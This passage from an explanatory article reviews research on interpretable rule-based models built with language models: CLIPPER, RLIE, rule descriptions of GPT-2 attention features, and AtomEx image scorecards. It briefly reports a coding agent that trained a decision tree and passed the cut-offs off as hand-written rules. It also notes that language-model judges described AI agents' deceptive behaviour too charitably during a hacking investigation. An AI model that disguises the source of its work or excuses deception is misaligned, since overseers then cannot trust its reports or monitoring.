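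CLIPPER's advantage was clearest when there were few training cases, which suggests that the language model uses background knowledge to make up for missing data. Kumar and colleagues tested this by replacing the names of the datasets, features, classes and categories with arbitrary labels, so that "age" might become "a01". With 250 cases and eight datasets, CLIPPER's error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%, slightly above SLIPPER's 23.1%. The effect varied by dataset, with error rising by 3.3 percentage points for the safety of drinking water and falling by 2.2 for whether students go to college.

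Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Trees*, also found that language models predicted less accurately without the feature names and task description. Their method relies on this knowledge even more than CLIPPER does. The language model writes single-condition rules, such as "age >= 20", without seeing any cases, and a program arranges them into a tree using a few labelled cases. The language model then reviews each path through the tree and can overrule the class the data suggest if it is confident enough. Unless the program marks these changes, a reader can't tell which predictions come from the data and which from the model's judgment.

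The gains were larger on text. On five datasets of spam and customer reviews, CLIPPER's error with 750 training cases was 14.8%, compared with 26.0% for SLIPPER. This was partly because CLIPPER used the text itself, while SLIPPER used only a record of which words appeared in it. Limiting CLIPPER to single words too raised its error only to 16.4%.

These datasets have been public for years, so the language model may have seen them in training. Kumar and colleagues therefore added a set of economics abstracts whose labels appeared after the model's training data ended. CLIPPER's error was 6.9% when it read the text and 9.0% when it was limited to single words, while SLIPPER's was 8.4%. On this dataset, at least with 750 cases, CLIPPER did better than SLIPPER because it could write richer conditions.

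### Weights, code and search patterns

CLIPPER's models are small, with medians of 4.5 to 13.5 rules depending on the version and the amount of data, although one version produced anywhere from 1 to 74 rules with 2,000 training cases. Kumar and colleagues consider the medians well within what people can inspect, but they didn't test this with readers. They also note that one rule can contain several operations, so the number of rules doesn't measure human effort.

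Adding up CLIPPER's rules is less confusing than adding up those of many other models, because every rule it keeps supports "yes" and only the default supports "no". The rules therefore never contradict each other, and the model works like a scorecard. A "yes" may still need two or three rules together, in which case no single rule is a sufficient reason for it.

The weights are harder to interpret. In the income rule, p is almost nine times q, yet only 17 of the 23 people it covered, or 74%, were high earners. The weights of later rules are even harder to interpret because they depend on which cases the earlier rules got wrong. As in a decision list, readers need to know the earlier rules to fully understand a later one.

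Code can also look clearer than it is. Kumar and colleagues used CLIPPER to extract facts such as age and blood values from medical notes. One of its rules for a patient's sex uses a regular expression, a formal search pattern:

`\b(?:woman|female|girl)\b`

The rule returns "Female" if any of these three words occurs in the note. It tests only whether a word is present, though a doctor would naturally take it to be about the patient. It would also return "Female" for a man whose note mentions that he lives with "a woman of 60".

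Other extraction rules are short programs, some with arithmetic. They found 91% of the requested values, compared with 86% for regular expressions. The rules for a single fact, such as a patient's age, typically consisted of six functions and about 80 lines of code. Few doctors could check this code, although a programmer can check every line.

Readable rules may not show where they came from. Kumar and colleagues also gave the whole task to general coding agents, which were supposed to examine the data and write the rules themselves. In 10 of 24 runs, OpenAI's model Sol installed existing machine-learning software. In one of these, it trained a decision tree and copied the cut-offs into IF-THEN rules. When the researchers explicitly prohibited this, Sol's error rose from 20.7% to 22.9%. The rules had the required form in both cases, so a reader could easily have been wrong to assume that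 a language model had chosen the cut-offs for their meaning.

### Conditions that only a model can judge

Rules written in plain English avoid the problem of unreadable code. In *RLIE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes rules such as "Headlines that frame content as a surprising outcome provoke curiosity." Anyone can understand this rule, but a program can't check it with a simple comparison, as it can with "age >= 30". Applying the rule requires judgment, and in RLIE a language model judges whether a headline is surprising.

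The method starts by showing the language model 20 examples and asking for five rules. The model then applies each rule to every training case. Its judgment z is 1 if the rule supports one class, −1 if it supports the other, and 0 if the rule doesn't apply. RLIE discards rules that apply to less than 20% of the cases and combines the rest with logistic regression:

`P(yes) = σ(b + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + ...)`

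The function σ turns any total into a probability, b is a constant, and each β is the weight of a rule. A penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful rules to zero. The program then gives the language model the 20 cases with the largest errors, prompts it for new or revised rules, and repeats the process, keeping at most ten rules.

With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the language model, RLIE correctly classified 70.9% of hotel reviews as genuine or fake and 90.7% of texts as written by a person or an AI. When Yang and colleagues instead gave the language model all the rules and let it decide, accuracy fell to 65.7% and 89.6%. Showing it the rules' weights as well lowered accuracy further, to 65.4% and 85.2%. The language model was better at proposing and applying single rules than at combining them, so it makes sense to combine them with ordinary statistics.

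That addition is fully transparent, but the z values that go into it are not. One rule about retweets favours a personal voice if it conveys "authenticity". Two people could easily disagree about whether a tweet does that, and the model might disagree with both. A reader who judges the condition differently from the model may get a different prediction despite understanding the rule and adding correctly. Yang and colleagues don't compare the model's judgments with people's, so nobody knows how often this would happen.

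RLIE's prompt describes the language model as a social media expert, gives it one rule and two tweets, and asks which tweet will get more retweets according to the rule. The answer may therefore also depend on what the model learned in training about popular tweets. In that case, the published accuracy would partly reflect knowledge the rule doesn't contain, and a person who followed only the rule would do worse. Asking only whether each tweet has the property the rule describes would reduce this risk.

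RLIE's final model for headlines had three rules, with weights of 0.039 for surprise, 0.005 for relatable content and zero for urgency. If the probability is 50% without the surprise rule, the rule raises it to only 51%. That can be enough to change the prediction, but someone who sees the rule without its weight would probably expect a much stronger effect.

Kumar and colleagues give a practical reason to prefer conditions that code can check. In 2026, when the evaluation group METR investigated a hacking incident involving AI agents, its investigators used AI to help write simple search patterns for sorting the agents' messages. Such patterns may be crude, but people can find out exactly what they missed. The investigators chose them over having a language model judge each message because they had noticed that such judges tended to describe the agents' deceptive behaviour too charitably.

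### Word patterns inside GPT-2

*Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) used rules to describe parts of a language model, GPT-2 small. It studied the model's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words when the model processes the current one. A separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks each head's output down into features, each of which is active in only some texts.

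Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and guessing what they have in common. Friedman and colleagues instead worked out from the model's weights which pairs of words should activate it. In simplified form, the calculation is:

`activation = sum over the words so far of (attention to the word × its effect on the feature)`

A word therefore activates a feature if it has a positive effect on it and the current word directs enough attention to it. For one feature in the first layer, a single pair explained most of the examples:

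`IF "If" appears earlier AND the current word is "then" THEN the feature is active`

Other features need many pairs. One that responds to texts about cars has rules for pairs such as "vehicle" followed by "sober", "vehicle" followed by "cruise", and "truck" followed by "seat". To find the rules for a feature, the program takes the 100 inputs with the largest effect on it and, for each, the 100 inputs that direct the most attention to that input. It then ranks the resulting 10,000 pairs by importance.

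About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well. A reader doesn't have to combine them, since any one of them is supposed to activate the feature. The test was fairly easy, however, because the rules only had to distinguish the texts that activated a feature most strongly from random texts that didn't activate it at all. The test therefore included few texts that seemed likely to activate the feature but didn't.

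The rules fitted worse in later layers, where they are also harder to read. In the first layer, each condition stands for a word. In later layers, the conditions are features that the model has computed from many words, and someone has to interpret those features before the rule makes sense. The THEN-part has the same problem in every layer, because "feature 94 is active" explains little unless you know what feature 94 represents.

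Some patterns also depend on what a text doesn't contain. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://", but the word "twitter" suppresses it. A head has a fixed amount of attention to distribute, and "com" directs more of it to "twitter" than to "://". Since "twitter" has almost no effect on the feature, the activation drops. The full rule is:

`IF "://" appears earlier AND "twitter" does not AND the current word is "com" THEN active`

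Someone who reads only the texts that activate this feature will see one web address after another and probably conclude that it detects them. Nothing in those texts draws attention to the missing word, so that condition is as easy to overlook as the ones that "else" leaves unstated in a decision list.

Such absence rules are common. Friedman and colleagues give different figures for the first layer, over a quarter of features in one place and over a third in another, and they found that the share grows in later layers. They also confirmed the effect by putting one to four copies of a suppressing word in front of a text, and the activation fell further with each copy.

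Counting rules are just as hard to spot, and Friedman and colleagues isolated only a few examples. One feature is more active the more often "games" appears. Attention can produce this when a head divides its attention equally between a neutral marker at the start of the text and every occurrence of "games". The word then gets 1/2 of the attention with one occurrence, 2/3 with two, and 3/4 with three. A feature that needs more than 60% to become active will respond only from the second occurrence on, which a rule about whether "games" is present can't express.

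GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the researchers allowed 2,048 features for each. At 100 rules per feature, describing all the heads this way would take about 30 million rules, not counting any for the layers between the attention layers. GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and is tiny compared with current models, so the results may not carry over to newer ones. Such rules are more useful for checking what a particular feature does than for explaining why a model wrote a particular sentence.

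### A short scorecard with unfamiliar parts

A large number of rules is not the only obstacle. Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEx*, explain image classifiers with scorecards of at most six conditions. They argue that an explanation needs parts that people can recognise and a simple way to combine them. Their program learns to divide images into recurring parts and gives points for each part that covers enough of the picture. This is the card for beagles:

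| Part | Share of the image needed | Points |
|---|---|---|
| top of the head | 0.64% | 5 |
| paws and legs | 0.86% | 2 |
| muzzle and face | 4.82% | 2 |
| ears | 0.67% | 2 |
| neck and back | 1.28% | 2 |

The card labels the image "beagle" if the total is at least 6. Across 20 randomly chosen image classes, such cards agreed with the classifier about 98% of the time, giving equal weight to its "yes" and "no" answers. They did much worse on similar objects. Among images from the five most similar classes, they rejected only 62% of those the classifier rejected.

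Tredowicz and colleagues then tested whether people could use the cards. Thirty volunteers studied cards for a prairie chicken, a beagle and a school bus, without being told what the classifier was looking for. The cards identified the parts by colour. For each card, they saw six solved examples with the parts marked, then predicted the classifier's answer for eight new photos. They were right 60.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 87.5% for perfect use of the cards.

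The arithmetic can hardly have been the problem, since the cards only required adding a few small numbers. In the experiments with aliens, people applied longer sets of rules with few mistakes, but they could tell at once whether a condition such as "it is the weekend" was true. With the cards, people had to find the parts in each new photo and estimate whether those parts covered enough of it. Nobody can reliably see whether a dog's ears fill 0.6% or 0.7% of a picture.

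Names for the parts might have helped, but they can also mislead. The researchers chose the names in the table after looking at examples. For a photo of a black dog with a visible head, the card gave no points for "top of the head" because the program hadn't assigned that region to the part. A person who followed the printed words would have added five points and wrongly predicted "beagle".

The volunteers did best on photos of the target object, getting 79.3% right. They got 53.3% right on similar objects that both the card and the classifier rejected, and 45.6% on less similar ones. This pattern suggests that many of them simply used the examples to work out the target object, such as a school bus. The study had no group that saw the examples without a card, so we can't tell whether the cards helped. The task was also deliberately difficult, with many lookalikes among the photos, and people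 who practised longer might do better.
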